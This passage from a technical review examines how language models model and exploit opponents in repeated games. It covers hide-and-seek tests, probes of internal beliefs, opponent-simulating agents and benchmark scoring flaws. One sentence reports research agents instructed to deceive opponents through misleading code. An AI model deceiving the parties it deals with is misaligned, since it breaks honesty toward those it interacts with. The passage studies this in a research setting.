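| GPT-5.4 | Level 2 | +1.7 (−1.2 to 4.5) | +9.0 (3.9 to 14.1) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Level 2 | +2.1 (−1.0 to 5.4) | −1.0 (−6.9 to 5.2) |
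| Qwen2.5-32B | Repeats after a win, switches after a loss | −26.8 (−30.4 to −22.9) | −31.9 (−34.0 to −29.6) |

GPT-5.4's gain as hider was about four and a half more wins in 50 rounds. Xie and colleagues turned off its reasoning for this test, so writing out a prediction may have helped mainly by giving the model room to reason. Asking it to write a similar amount about something unrelated to the opponent would help show whether the content of the prediction mattered.

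The losses are harder to interpret. The runs with open models were done at different times with different prompts, and one prompt asked hiders to predict the opponent's next "hiding action", although the opponent was seeking. That mistake can't explain why Qwen2.5-32B also lost so much when it was the seeker. The model may have been following a simple habit, such as alternating, which works almost perfectly against this opponent, and having to explain itself may have disrupted that habit.

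Weak models can also fail at the simple step of choosing a reply that fits their own prediction. In one set of games against the level-2 program, Qwen2.5-7B named the fitting reply in 959 of 1,000 decisions as hider but only 394 of 1,000 as seeker. In both roles it mostly named the opposite of what it predicted, which is right only for a hider. In a separate test with medium reasoning effort, GPT-5.4's action fitted its prediction in all 54 decisions in each of three answer formats.

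### Better play without better forecasts

Xie and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 9,600 decisions from earlier games, each labelled with the best reply to what the opponent did next. Against the level-2 program, its average score per game rose by 15.8 points to +2.3 as seeker and by 13.2 points to −1.2 as hider. Against GPT-5.4, an opponent not included in its training, it scored +1.9 as seeker but −14.7 as hider.

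They used recorded games to test whether such training improves forecasts, since a forecast can't change what happens next in a recorded game. They scored each forecast by the squared difference between the model's probability and the program's true odds, so a forecast that is off by 20 percentage points has an error of 0.04. A version of the model trained to name the opponent's strategy and next action as well as its own move also played better than before. But its average error on six recorded games was 0.131, compared with 0.168 for the untrained model and 0.052 for always answering 50 per cent.

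A model can improve its play and still forecast badly because the best reply in this game depends only on which action is more likely. If the true probability of an action is 55 per cent and the model predicts 95 per cent, it still chooses the best reply, but its forecast has a squared error of 0.16. Consistent reasoning doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. In another training run, which rewarded accurate probabilities and consistent answers, the model's prediction, stated best reply and final action agreed more than 99 per cent of the time, but its forecasts were worse than always answering 50 per cent.

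### Withholding the opponent's description

Training directly on the opponent's odds worked much better, as long as the model also received a description of the opponent program. The description gave its level, its settings, the quantities it tracks and their starting values, but not how it updates those quantities. A Qwen2.5-7B model trained this way had an average error of 0.012 with the description, or a typical miss of about 11 percentage points. On the same 540 decisions without the description, the error was 0.052, or about 23 points. Always answering 50 per cent gave a similar error, 0.059, on an earlier set of similar games.

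This comparison overstates how badly the model infers, because every prompt in its training had included the description, so prompts without one were unfamiliar as well as less informative. Xie and colleagues therefore continued training two copies of the model, one that always received the description and one that received it in only half of the examples. On new games with no description, the first copy had an error of 0.049 and the second 0.034. With the description, both had errors of about 0.009. Training on some examples without the description therefore closed about two fifths of the gap between the errors with and without it.

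Forecasts improved against the level-1 and level-2 programs but worsened against the level-0 program. It is unclear whether the forecasts against the level-2 program were better than always answering 50 per cent.

The task was also easier than facing a truly hidden opponent. All the opponents in this experiment used the same settings and differed only in level, so a model trained on them had to identify which of three known learners it faced. An agent in a two-phase test has no set of known opponents to choose from.

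### Supplying the opponent's beliefs

In one test, GPT-5.4 received the opponent program's exact update rules and kept its own running record of the program's internal numbers. It calculated the opponent's odds to within 0.001 in 52 of 54 decisions, so it could do the arithmetic. When it had neither the rules nor the opponent's identity, its average error was about 0.06 over 216 decisions from 24 ten-round games. Asking it to state the opponent's belief before making its forecast made no clear difference, and the beliefs it stated were less accurate than always answering 50 per cent.

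A ten-round history may not contain enough information for a perfect forecast, so some of that error could be unavoidable. A small predictor that Xie and colleagues trained on other games had an error of 0.019 when given the same histories. This suggests that GPT-5.4 missed usable evidence, although the predictor had the advantage of prior training on this kind of opponent.

GPT-5.4 then faced the same 54 decisions twice, once with its own guess at the opponent program's belief about its next action and once with the program's true belief. It chose the best action in 36 decisions (66.7 per cent) with its own guess and in 52 (96.3 per cent) with the true belief. Its forecast error fell from 0.043 to 0.015.

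The model made much worse choices with beliefs copied from other games than with true ones, so the benefit came from the content of the belief and not just from having a number in the prompt. In a separate test, a trained Qwen model was less sensitive to whether the beliefs were true. Swapping true beliefs for ones from other games changed 62 of its 600 actions but did not clearly make its forecasts worse.

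GPT-5.4 needed little insight into the opponent to use the belief. A seeker that expects the model to go left will probably go left too, so the model, as the hider, should go right. The test shows that the model can apply a short rule like this once it knows what the opponent expects, but not that it represents the opponent's mind as a person might.

The 54 decisions came from six games, nine from each, and decisions within a game are not independent. Two games could in principle account for the entire gain of 16 correct choices. Resampling whole games still gives a clear reduction in expected losses of 0.19 points a round (interval 0.11 to 0.27), but six games are too few for a precise interval. Each combination of role and opponent level appeared in one game, so the results can't show which combination the beliefs helped most in.

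The results also can't be combined to describe a single model. The effect of withholding a description was measured on a small Qwen model, and the effect of supplying beliefs on GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 played live games with reasoning turned off but made forecasts on recorded games with reasoning turned on. Xie and colleagues did not supply beliefs during live play, where better moves would also change what the opponent learns. It is therefore unknown how many more points GPT-5.4 would win if it knew the opponent's beliefs rather than having to infer them.

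### Reading a model's expectations from its internal state

A language model's stated estimate of its opponent's strategy may differ from the estimate it has formed internally. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, by Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (May 2026), tries to measure both. Each layer of a language model turns its input into a long list of numbers. Sobotka and colleagues recorded one such list at the end of the prompt, just before the model chose its move, and fitted a weighted sum of these numbers to estimate the opponent's true strategy. They call this estimate the model's internal belief.

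The experiments tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS-20B. The main ones used repeated two-action games against an opponent that chose each action with fixed odds, and others used a version of poker and a game of hidden identities. In four of five tasks, the models' internal beliefs were more accurate than the answers they gave when asked.

The comparison favours the internal beliefs because the formula that reads them learned from thousands of labelled examples, while the models had to answer without that training. Counting is enough to estimate an opponent's odds from a history, and a formula fitted directly to the raw history did almost as well as the one that used the model's internal state. The evidence is stronger for tasks that counting can't solve. When the prompt described two possible types of opponent, the formula fitted to the raw history did no better than guessing which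 one the model was facing, but the internal state contained the answer fairly often, so the model must have done some of the inference itself.

This step from observations to beliefs became less reliable as the inference got longer. In the easiest version, one type might play action A 28 per cent of the time and the other 63 per cent. The larger models' internal beliefs about the type were correct more than 75 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell below 65 per cent when each type's odds of playing A differed between "red" and "blue" rounds. It was sometimes close to guessing when the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, so the model had to derive the odds.

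Models also learned less from later rounds. In the example above, seeing action A should multiply the odds in favour of the second type by 0.63/0.28, or 2.25. Llama's internal beliefs changed by about the right amount in early rounds but by too little later. By round 10, the correlation between the models' updates and the correct ones had fallen to less than half its initial value. In a two-phase test, a model with this weakness might make poor use of a second exploration game.

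The models also made poor use of their beliefs when choosing actions. Sobotka and colleagues calculated the best response to each model's internal belief in 1,000 games. This response would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95 per cent of them. Llama's average payoff was only 34 per cent of the way from random to perfect play. Acting on its internal beliefs would have closed 96 per cent of the remaining gap.

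Much of this loss may come from errors unrelated to the opponent. The payoffs were random numbers between 0 and 10, and in half of all such games, one action is better whatever the other player does. A model that chooses the worse action in those games has misjudged the payoffs. Llama also preferred whichever action was labelled A, even when the prompt listed it second.

Sobotka and colleagues also altered the model's internal state to suggest a different opponent strategy. Its choices moved in the expected direction in about 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Writing the internal belief into the prompt affected its choices more but didn't consistently raise payoffs. GPT-5.4 did improve in hide-and-seek, perhaps because it received true beliefs and could apply a one-step rule, while the older models received estimates and had to weigh four payoffs against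 each other.

In the simplest games, newer models had mostly overcome the failure to act on their stated beliefs. GPT-5.4 mini could have earned more by doing so in only 8.5 per cent of two-action games, but in 28.1 per cent of three-action games. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before answering, stated more accurate beliefs and largely lost the preference for a particular label. Their belief updates still weakened over time, but more slowly.

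One result suggests that a model's good play is not reliable evidence of its beliefs about its opponent. Llama chose the best response 94 per cent of the time in the version where types differed only in their payoffs, but its internal state revealed less about the opponent's type in that version than in any other. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that it may have responded directly to the opponent's past actions without identifying the type.

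### Predicting from the sidelines

An observer doesn't choose any moves, so watching a game tests only forecasting. In Wang and Liu's test, models watched 200 rounds of rock-paper-scissors with a list of 19 candidate strategies in the prompt, and they could look back at the last 50 rounds. The table shows how often each model correctly named both players' strategies.

| Players | o3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o mini |
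|---|---|---|---|
| A random player who favours rock, and constant paper | 57.5% | 21.5% | 0% |
| Two random players with different odds | 41.5% | 0% | 0% |
| A random player, and one who reacts to the other's throws | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0% |

According to Wang and Liu, o3 counted how often each player made each throw and looked for the closest match on the list of strategies. This works for players with fixed odds. But a reactive player's overall counts can look the same as a random player's, so recognising one requires comparing each throw with what the other player did before it. The models only had to check for the reactive strategy, not think of it themselves, because it was on the list.

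Models can learn nearly as much by watching games as by experimenting if they see enough games. In *RevengeBench*, models try to rebuild a hidden program as code. They see 20 games at each of five stages and can also design opponents to test the program. The twelve models closed between 34 and 72 per cent of the gap between a simple starting program and the hidden one. Four of them also did the task without experiments. Experimenting reduced the average error (where 0 is a perfect copy) from 0.16 to 0.15 for GPT-5 and from 0.26 to 0.20 for DeepSeek v4 Pro, and made almost no difference for the other two. Experiments may matter more in a test with only one or two exploration games, because far fewer situations come up by chance.

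*Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) examines how well an observer can predict an unfamiliar agent from at most 16 of its earlier games. The agents were 91 programs that student teams had built for a competition in bargaining and price negotiation, all running on small versions of Google's Gemini 2.5. One task was to predict whether the agent would accept an offer. The score is the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen accepted offer above a randomly chosen rejected one, so guessing scores 0.5.

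The obvious approach is to show a language model an agent's earlier games and ask it to predict what the agent will do next. In negotiation, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.49 with no earlier games, 0.68 with two and 0.79 with 16, so it could learn something about a particular agent from that agent's earlier games. It was much worse at predicting the size of the agent's next offer. In bargaining, even with 16 games, these predictions were typically less accurate than always guessing the average offer.

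Shapira and colleagues did better with a statistical model that combined the state of the game, the dialogue and the internal state of a small language model as it read the game. With 16 earlier games, the best versions scored 0.83 in bargaining and 0.85 in negotiation. The small model's internal state was more useful than its stated prediction, which fits the finding of Sobotka and colleagues that models can contain information that is missing from their answers.

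But the statistical model could learn from up to 3,000 decisions by other agents, and Gemini had none. In negotiation, the best version scored 0.81 before it saw any games by the agent it was predicting, so most of its accuracy came from knowing how such agents usually behave, and only a little from inferring how this one did. Seeing the agent's own games mattered more in bargaining, where the best score rose from 0.67 to 0.83. The 91 agents include several versions of some teams' programs, so they are less varied than 91 separately designed agents would be. Since the predictors never played, the study can't show whether their forecasts would have led to better deals.

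### When the opponent's program is visible

In an open-source game, each player submits a program and can read the other's. Players don't have to infer a strategy from past play, so these games show what remains difficult once an agent has its opponent's complete strategy.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player who always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time with comments and revealing class names removed from the code. It was still right 84 per cent of the time when every name in the code was a meaningless string, so it was not just recognising famous strategies by name. Models made more mistakes on programs that involve chance.

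So o4-mini was wrong about one program in eight even when it was given the whole strategy. The question was also easy, because it concerned a single opponent and required no best response. An agent that can read a strategy still has to calculate what that strategy will do.

An agent that can read its opponent's code can skip some experiments, such as defecting to tell an unconditional cooperator from tit-for-tat or grim trigger.

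Having the opponent's code to consult can also help when an agent has to reconstruct that code itself. In *RevengeBench*, models writing a program to beat the hidden one did better when they could consult their own reconstruction of its code, and the weaker models benefited most. Writing down an explicit strategy, even an imperfect one, seems to help models that would otherwise struggle to plan against the opponent.

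In an open-source game, unlike a two-phase test with a hidden opponent, the opponent's program can read the agent's program and base its behavior on it, for example by cooperating only with programs that would cooperate in return. The opponent's behavior therefore can't be worked out until the agent has decided on its own program. Game theorists look for a program equilibrium, a set of programs in which no player can do better by replacing only its own.

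Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents built on Kimi K2, an open model, rewrite their programs over ten stages. At each stage, an agent could read its opponent's program from the previous stage. Agents told to deceive, including through misleading code, did not score much higher than their opponents. Because both sides could change their programs between stages, even an agent that fully understood its opponent's last program still had to predict what the next one would do.

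## Agents that keep an explicit model of the opponent

Several research groups have built agents that infer the opponent's strategy as a separate, visible step. A program around the language model makes it commit to guesses about the opponent and uses them to decide what to play. Most of these agents work in roughly the same way:

1. Propose some candidate strategies.
2. Score each candidate by how well it predicts the opponent's moves so far.
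3. Choose a candidate.
4. Play the best response to it, then update the scores after the next round.

Suppose an agent playing rock-paper-scissors considers two strategies its opponent might be using, equally likely at first. One always throws rock, and the other picks all three throws with equal odds. The opponent then throws rock three times. The probability of this is 1 under the first strategy and (1/3)³, or 1 in 27, under the second. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of these probabilities, so even odds become 27 to 1. The agent's probability that the opponent always throws rock is now 96.4 per cent.

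The starting odds also affect how much evidence the agent needs. If it initially thought constant rock was a hundred times less likely than random play, it would need to see five rocks to favour constant rock. A single paper or scissors would rule that strategy out.

In this example, the agent should throw paper from the first round, because all throws do equally well against the random player. The probabilities affect the agent's choice only when no single reply is best against every candidate.

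When candidate models of the opponent predict different moves, acting on only one of them can lose points. Suppose the agent gives a 40 per cent chance to a candidate that will throw rock next, 35 per cent to one that will throw scissors and 25 per cent to one that will throw paper. Paper is the best response to the likeliest candidate, but it earns only 0.05 points on average. Rock earns 0.10, because it beats the second-likeliest candidate and ties with the likeliest. The best choice takes all the candidates into account, but this takes a lot of computation when each one requires a long simulation.

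### Asking for a prediction first

The simplest agents predict the opponent's next move without keeping a list of candidate strategies. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata and colleagues prompted a model twice in each round, first to predict the other player's next move and then to choose its own move given that prediction. Kang (2026) reports in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* that this improved coordination in some repeated games.

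An explicit model of the opponent could help in the battle of the sexes, a game in which two players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one. If the other player alternates between the options, an agent that predicts the next choice can coordinate by matching it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the same method can backfire. With Kang's payoffs, an agent whose opponent cooperates earns 3 points by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so correctly predicting cooperation leads the agent to defect and lose the opponent's cooperation. The agent also needs to predict how the opponent will react to its move. In hide-and-seek, a similar prompt clearly helped GPT-5.4 only when it was the hider.

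### Hypotheses written in words

In a design called Hypothetical Minds, the language model writes its own hypotheses about the opponent's strategy in ordinary language, such as "the opponent counters my previous move". *Solving Repeated Games with Large Language Model* (Liu, Zhang and Wen, 2026) extends this design into an agent called Reflective Hypothetical Mind.

In each round, their program takes the three highest-scoring hypotheses and asks the model what the opponent would do next if each were true. A correct prediction earns a reward *r* of +1 and a wrong one earns −1. The program then moves the hypothesis's value *V* 30 per cent of the way towards the reward:

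V ← V + 0.3 (r − V)

A hypothesis guides play only while its value is at least 0.7. If several hypotheses qualify, a vote over their predictions determines the opponent's expected next move. The model also writes new hypotheses as the game goes on, building on the ones that have scored well.

A hypothesis that starts at zero needs four correct predictions in a row to qualify, as its value rises to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and then 0.76. "Always rock" would therefore not qualify after three rocks, although Bayes' rule already favours it by 27 to 1 in the earlier example. One wrong prediction disqualifies any hypothesis, because even a value of 1 drops to 0.4.

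These settings suit opponents that follow a rule exactly. Against an opponent that throws rock nine times in ten, the right hypothesis would keep losing its status. The scoring also can't properly credit a hypothesis such as "rock or scissors with equal odds", because its predictions would be right only half the time and its value would stay near zero. ORACLE's opponent of this kind is the one that almost every model failed to beat.

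Liu and colleagues argue that the original design often predicts well but fails to turn its predictions into a good plan. Their example is a prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, in which the agent defects for a quick gain and then gets stuck in mutual defection. With their payoffs, defecting throughout a ten-round game earns 28 points, while the best response earns 60.

The new agent therefore calculates its regret for each round, which is how much more it could have earned against the opponent's actual move. It scores possible plans by expected payoff, with a penalty for regret, and looks for a new plan when the current one stops working.

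However, the regret formula can't explain how the agent escapes mutual defection. Defecting earns more than cooperating whether the opponent cooperates (10 points rather than 6) or defects (2 rather than 0), so only cooperation causes regret. The agent does return to cooperation in the game that Liu and colleagues show, probably because of what the language model writes when it reflects on the history.

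In the tests, the agent used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and played each match five times. The baselines were GPT-4o alone, the original design, and Reflexion, in which the model writes a critique of its last move before making the next one.

In 20-round games of rock-paper-scissors, each opponent always threw the same action, cycled through all three, or copied the agent's last throw. The new agent scored highest against all of them, although the original design did about as well against the constant opponents. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o on its own did best against three of the six opponents, including grim trigger.

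The new agent also did best at Colonel Blotto, in which players divide troops among battlefields, and its lead grew with the number of troops. Liu and colleagues show the scores only as bar charts, so the gains are hard to quantify, and five matches are too few to draw firm conclusions from small differences.

### Choosing from a menu and simulating the rest

Kang limits the language model to choosing from a menu of named strategies with short descriptions. In each round, the model receives the menu, the rules and the history. It must answer with one name, sampled according to the probability it assigns to each strategy.

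The program then simulates the coming rounds between the named strategy and each strategy the agent could follow. It picks the agent strategy with the highest average payoff and plays that strategy's next move. The language model never chooses a move. Kang calls this method posterior sampling with best response, because the agent samples from its updated, or posterior, beliefs.

Predicting only the opponent's next move misses the later effects of the agent's own move, and simulation fixes this. In Kang's prisoner's dilemma, the target strategy punishes a defection for three rounds. Defecting earns 5 points immediately and at most zero in each of the next three rounds, while cooperating in all four rounds earns 12.

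Kang tested the method with two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, an open model, playing each other for at least 200 rounds. They played five games, including the prisoner's dilemma, the battle of the sexes and a game about shops that take turns to run promotions. The baselines were Akata and colleagues' two-prompt method and the same model with its reasoning turned off.

The first measure was whether the players reached a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could gain by changing only its own strategy. The second was stricter and required a particular cooperative pattern, such as taking turns to run promotions. The table shows how often play in rounds 190 to 200 met each standard, averaged over 20 matches per game.

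| Standard | Model alone | Prediction first | Posterior sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions from any listed equilibrium | 100% in four games, 0% in one | 100% in all five | 100% in all five |
| The cooperative pattern | 0% in all five | 0% in all five | 99.5–100% |
| The cooperative pattern, with payoffs learned from noisy results | 0–10% | 0–15% | 73–79% |

In the experiments in the last two rows, the prompt specified which strategy the model should "strongly expect" from the other player, so the large gaps are not evidence that the agent inferred a hidden strategy. The baselines received the same hint but had no program to simulate its consequences. As Kang acknowledges, the comparison tests whether an agent can carry out a cooperative plan once it has favourable beliefs about its opponent.

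### What the convergence theorem assumes

Kang also proves that if every player uses this method, their play eventually gets arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game.

The proof first bounds the average loss from acting on a single sampled candidate. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, this loss is at most the probability that two independent samples name different candidates, which is 1 − Σp², where *p* is the probability of each candidate. In the example with three rocks, the bound falls from 0.5 at the start to about 0.07, and it approaches zero as evidence accumulates.

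The most important assumption is that the candidate strategies include the opponent's true strategy, with a starting probability above zero. Under Bayes' rule, a strategy that starts at zero stays at zero, however well it predicts the opponent's moves.

The game must also eventually reveal any difference between candidates that would change how the agent should play. Kang guarantees this by choosing which candidates go on each menu. The prisoner's dilemma menu contains grim trigger, constant defection and six repeating patterns. It omits unconditional cooperation so that the agent doesn't have to tell it apart from grim trigger.

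Kang's check of the menus also assumes that the opponent follows one of the listed rules. In the experiments, the opponent was a second copy of the agent, which samples and plans again in every round, so its overall behaviour may not match any rule on the list.

The theorem excludes rock-paper-scissors and other games in which no pair of fixed actions is a pair of best responses to each other. It also gives no limit on how many rounds learning takes, so it doesn't establish whether an agent would learn enough in a practice game of 8 to 15 rounds.

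### Simulating the other negotiator

A short list of strategies is less practical in a negotiation, where the opponent can say almost anything. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a separate group from Google Research and the University of Maryland, instead uses a second language model to play the opponent.

The second model reads the transcripts of earlier negotiations, summarises how the opponent behaves and then imitates the opponent. The agent drafts five messages, each based on a different strategy. The program simulates the rest of the negotiation with the imitator for each draft, then sends the message that led to the best deal. When the imitator is uncertain how the opponent would respond, it assumes the response that is best for the agent. This encourages the agent to try new approaches, as in Chakraborty and Stone's algorithm.

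In one game, a seller with a production cost of 43 bargains with a buyer who can pay up to 63, and neither knows the other's limit. The opponent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could see all the earlier negotiations. The table shows the average gain over the same model without the extra steps. Liu and colleagues don't state the units, so the gains are useful only for comparing methods.

| Agent's model | Role | Judges the drafts without simulation | Simulates everything in one answer | Uses a separate imitator |
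|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Buyer | +0.7 | 0.0 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Seller | +2.1 | +1.4 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3 | Buyer | +4.1 | +2.6 | +10.0 |
| Qwen3 | Seller | +18.1 | +11.1 | +18.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | Buyer | −1.8 | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Llama 3.3 | Seller | +10.6 | +5.3 | +14.7 |

Using a separate imitator gave the best average in all six rows, but sometimes by a very small margin. When Qwen3 was the seller, nearly all the gain came from writing several drafts and picking one, which doesn't require a simulated opponent. The imitator made a clearer difference when Qwen3 was the buyer.

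There is also some direct evidence that the imitator learned. Liu and colleagues compared the draft it favoured with the one that would have done best in simulations with the real opponent, and the two matched more often as the number of past negotiations grew. By contrast, two ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash models that negotiated 20 times with the full history available mostly did no better in the last five negotiations than in the first five.

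With Gemini, the method used about 11 times as many tokens as the ordinary model when it wrote and simulated four drafts. Using ten drafts raised this to about 29 times as many, with almost no further gain.

### Recognising a strategy in a battle game

In *Strategy-Augmented Planning for Large Language Models via Opponent Exploitation*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025) prepared in advance for opponents in MicroRTS, a simple strategy game in which players gather resources, produce units and fight. They described each strategy by six features, including how many workers gather resources, when to build barracks and whether to attack or defend.

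Before the test, a language model wrote 50 strategies in this form. Thirty of them played each other, and a small neural network learned from the results to predict which of two strategies would win. During a game, a program summarises the opponent's actions, and the language model uses the summary to fill in the six features. The program then searches for the strategy with the highest predicted chance of beating that opponent, and the language model turns it into a plan. The agent repeats this process at regular intervals in case the opponent changes.

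With the open model Qwen2.5-72B, the agent won 90 per cent of games against the 30 strategies used in training and 95 per cent against the other 20. The best baseline that planned without choosing a strategy won 17 and 45 per cent, using the same model and the same written tips for playing the game. Xu and colleagues report an 85 per cent improvement over this baseline, which is the relative increase in average win rate from 52 to 97 per cent.

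It isn't clear how much of this came from recognising the opponent. In a separate test, the program was given the opponent's true strategy, and the reply it chose won 93 per cent of games against the 20 strategies left out of training. The full agent had to recognise those strategies itself and did just as well. It may have recognised them accurately, or some replies may beat most opponents. Playing the single best strategy in every game would help settle this, but Xu and colleagues report only the average results of fixed strategies.

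Removing other parts of the agent did lower its win rate, which averaged 92.5 per cent over both groups of strategies. It fell to 85 per cent when the language model, rather than the network, chose the reply, and to 55 per cent without the tips that people had written.

### Who does the inferring

The agents divide the work between the language model and the program in different ways:

| Agent | Where the candidates come from | What identifies the opponent | What chooses the reply |
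|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective Hypothetical Mind | The model writes them | The model makes predictions and the program scores them | The model, with a payoff formula |
| Posterior sampling | A fixed menu | The model names one | The program, by simulation |
| Opponent simulation | No list | A second model imitates past behaviour | The program, by simulation |
| Strategy-Augmented Planning | Six fixed features | The model fills them in from a summary | A trained network |

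In Reflective Hypothetical Mind, the language model does most of the inferring because it generates the rule and works out what the rule predicts, while the program only keeps count. The negotiation agent also relies on language models to infer the opponent's behavior.

Kang's language model has much less to do. Each menu lists eight strategies, and if the opponent follows one of them without deviating, a program could identify it within four rounds by crossing out every strategy that made a wrong prediction. Kang's software can replace the language model with a formula for scoring the menu, but the three experiments don't compare the two, so they don't show whether the language model adds anything to the inference.

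A good result from one of these agents is therefore evidence about the whole system. To attribute the result to the language model, testers would have to keep the program the same and replace the model's guesses with a simple formula or with guesses from a different game.

Unlike Carmel and Markovitch's 1998 agent, none of the four agents chooses moves specifically to tell its candidates apart. The negotiation agent's optimism encourages some exploration, and random sampling produces some by chance, but neither is designed to make the most use of unscored practice.

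### When the opponent is not on the menu

An agent that models its opponent by choosing from a fixed list of strategies will still pick one when none is right, and it may reject one that is nearly right.

Suppose the agent considers only two possible strategies, constant rock and random play, but the opponent throws rock 90 per cent of the time and paper and scissors 5 per cent each. The first throw that isn't rock rules out constant rock and leaves random play as the only candidate. The agent then treats every reply as equally good, although throwing paper would earn 0.85 points a round on average.

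Kang's optional formula reduces this problem by never giving an action a probability below one in a million, so a strategy can recover from a wrong prediction. But recovery is slow. In a game with two actions, a strategy that had scored the same as random play before a wrong prediction would need 19 correct predictions in a row to match random play again. Adding candidates that follow a rule most of the time would be better.

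Strategy-Augmented Planning partly tests this problem. The 20 strategies left out of training used the same six features as the others, so the agent could describe them exactly. Xu and colleagues also tested the agent against programs from past MicroRTS competitions, which did not come from this set of strategies. Against four of these programs, it did better than agents trained by trial and error. It did slightly worse against two and about as well against the rest. Apparently, an agent can choose a strong reply even with an imperfect description of its opponent.

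Reflective Hypothetical Mind can add to its list during a game, so it could in principle find a rule that no programmer anticipated. But the language model still has to generate that rule, and the players in Wang and colleagues' 300-round experiment apparently failed to do this against the hardest of the simple opponents.

Because a hypothesis has to reach a value of 0.7, the program can detect when none of them predicts well, which it couldn't do by comparing the candidates only with each other. But it then follows the most recent hypothesis anyway. In rock-paper-scissors, it would be safer to choose each action with equal probability until a hypothesis qualifies, since this averages zero against any opponent.

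## What the score of one recorded game measures

An agent that plays rock-paper-scissors at random averages zero points against any opponent. The same agent would score well above zero percent on ORACLE's game task because of how Yin and colleagues convert points into percentages.

### From points to a percentage

The score for a recorded game is

score = max(0, points earned) / points the best strategy would earn.

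A model's result against an opponent is its average score over four recorded games of different lengths.

Yin and colleagues subtract a point for each lost round so that luck will cancel out and a trivial strategy will average zero. But when a model finishes a game below zero, they record zero, so a random player's bad games no longer offset its good ones.

In ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors, a random player's total averages 1.02 points if negative totals count as zero. The best strategy earns 10 points against a cycling opponent, so the random player scores about a tenth of the maximum. Against an opponent that mixes two actions evenly, the best strategy earns only 5 points on average, so the same random play scores about a fifth. The chance level is highest in short games:

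| Rounds | Random play against a cycle | Random play against an even mixture of two actions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11% | 23% |
| 10 | 10% | 20% |
| 15 | 8% | 17% |

Five of ORACLE's six easy opponents play some version of rock-paper-scissors. Against these five, random play would average about 15 per cent in ten-round games. After one exploration game, Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking averaged 14 per cent, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 each averaged 20 per cent. These were the three weakest models, and they may have learned almost nothing about their opponents. If negative scores were kept, random play would average zero, which would make this easy to see.

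Yin and colleagues also propose an exploration efficiency ratio. A model that succeeds scores T\*/T, where T\* is the smallest number of turns that could reveal the hidden rule and T is the number the model used. A model that fails scores zero. However, models have to use all their turns. In one word puzzle printed in the paper, a model finds the answer on its fourth guess and then repeats it six times, so the ratio doesn't reflect that it needed only four guesses. The ratio is even less useful for games. Yin and colleagues estimate that one exploration game is enough to identify each of their two example opponents, so any model that succeeds after one game has a perfect ratio.

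### Luck in perfect play

If an opponent's actions are random, even a perfect player's score depends on luck. Against ORACLE's rock-and-scissors opponent, the best response is scissors, which beats rock under the reversed rules. Scissors earns an average of 5 points in ten rounds, but it earns 3 or fewer about 17 per cent of the time and 7 or more another 17 per cent.

Yin and colleagues don't say whether "the points the best strategy would earn" means the average (5 points) or the points that scissors would have earned against the opponent's actual throws. If it means the average, a perfect player would score 60 per cent or less in about one game in six, and more than 100 per cent in over a third of games. If it means the points for the actual throws, a perfect player would score 100 per cent in every game in which the opponent played rock at least once.

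None of the printed scores exceeds 100 per cent, which suggests that the testers either used the actual throws or capped the scores. Using the actual throws is better because it takes no extra work and removes the luck of the throws from the score.

If the testers used the average, four games are too few for a precise result. A perfect player's average over four ten-round games would have a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, so two perfect players could easily finish 20 points apart.

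Against an opponent that does not play randomly, a perfect player gets the same score every time, but an uninformed player can still score well by luck. For example, it might happen to repeat one of the actions that beat RPS7 Mapping.

Recording the best of several games would add more luck to the score. In the printed session, the program prints a message at the start of the recorded game that it will record the highest score. This makes no difference when there is only one recorded game. With two ten-round games against the rock-and-scissors opponent, a perfect player's higher score would average 5.9 points, compared with 5 for a single game.

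### One printed game, round by round

The session that Yin and colleagues print in full shows how much a score can depend on details of the rules. The opponent's visible actions fit only one of ORACLE's four loading-and-shooting opponents, the one that repeats load, load, shoot 2, load, shoot 1. The model's scouting supports this, because it shows that the opponent's first two shots used three bullets in total.

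The table shows all eight rounds of the recorded game. The log ends before the result of round 8, so the row for that round is inferred from the opponent's cycle and the rules.

| Round | Opponent | Model | Points, as logged | Points if being shot costs one | A best plan | Its points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | load | load | 0 | 0 | load | 0 |
| 2 | load | shoot 1 | +1 | +1 | load | 0 |
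| 3 | shoot 2 | load | 0 | −1 | defend 2 | +1 |
| 4 | load | shoot 1 | +1 | +1 | load | 0 |
| 5 | shoot 1 | load | 0 | −1 | defend 1 | +1 |
| 6 | load | shoot 1 | +1 | +1 | load | 0 |
| 7 | load | load | 0 | 0 | load | 0 |
| 8 | shoot 2 | shoot 1 | −1 | −1 | defend 2 | +1 |
| Total | | | 2 | 0 | | 3 |

No plan can earn more than three points. Every point takes at least one bullet, and loading a bullet takes a round that earns nothing. Four points in eight rounds would therefore take four rounds of loading and four of scoring, with exactly one bullet used for each point. But round 8 can't be either, because a bullet loaded then comes too late to fire, and scoring against that round's two-bullet shot takes at least two bullets. Deducting a point for being shot wouldn't change the maximum, because the plan in the table earns three points and defends against every shot.

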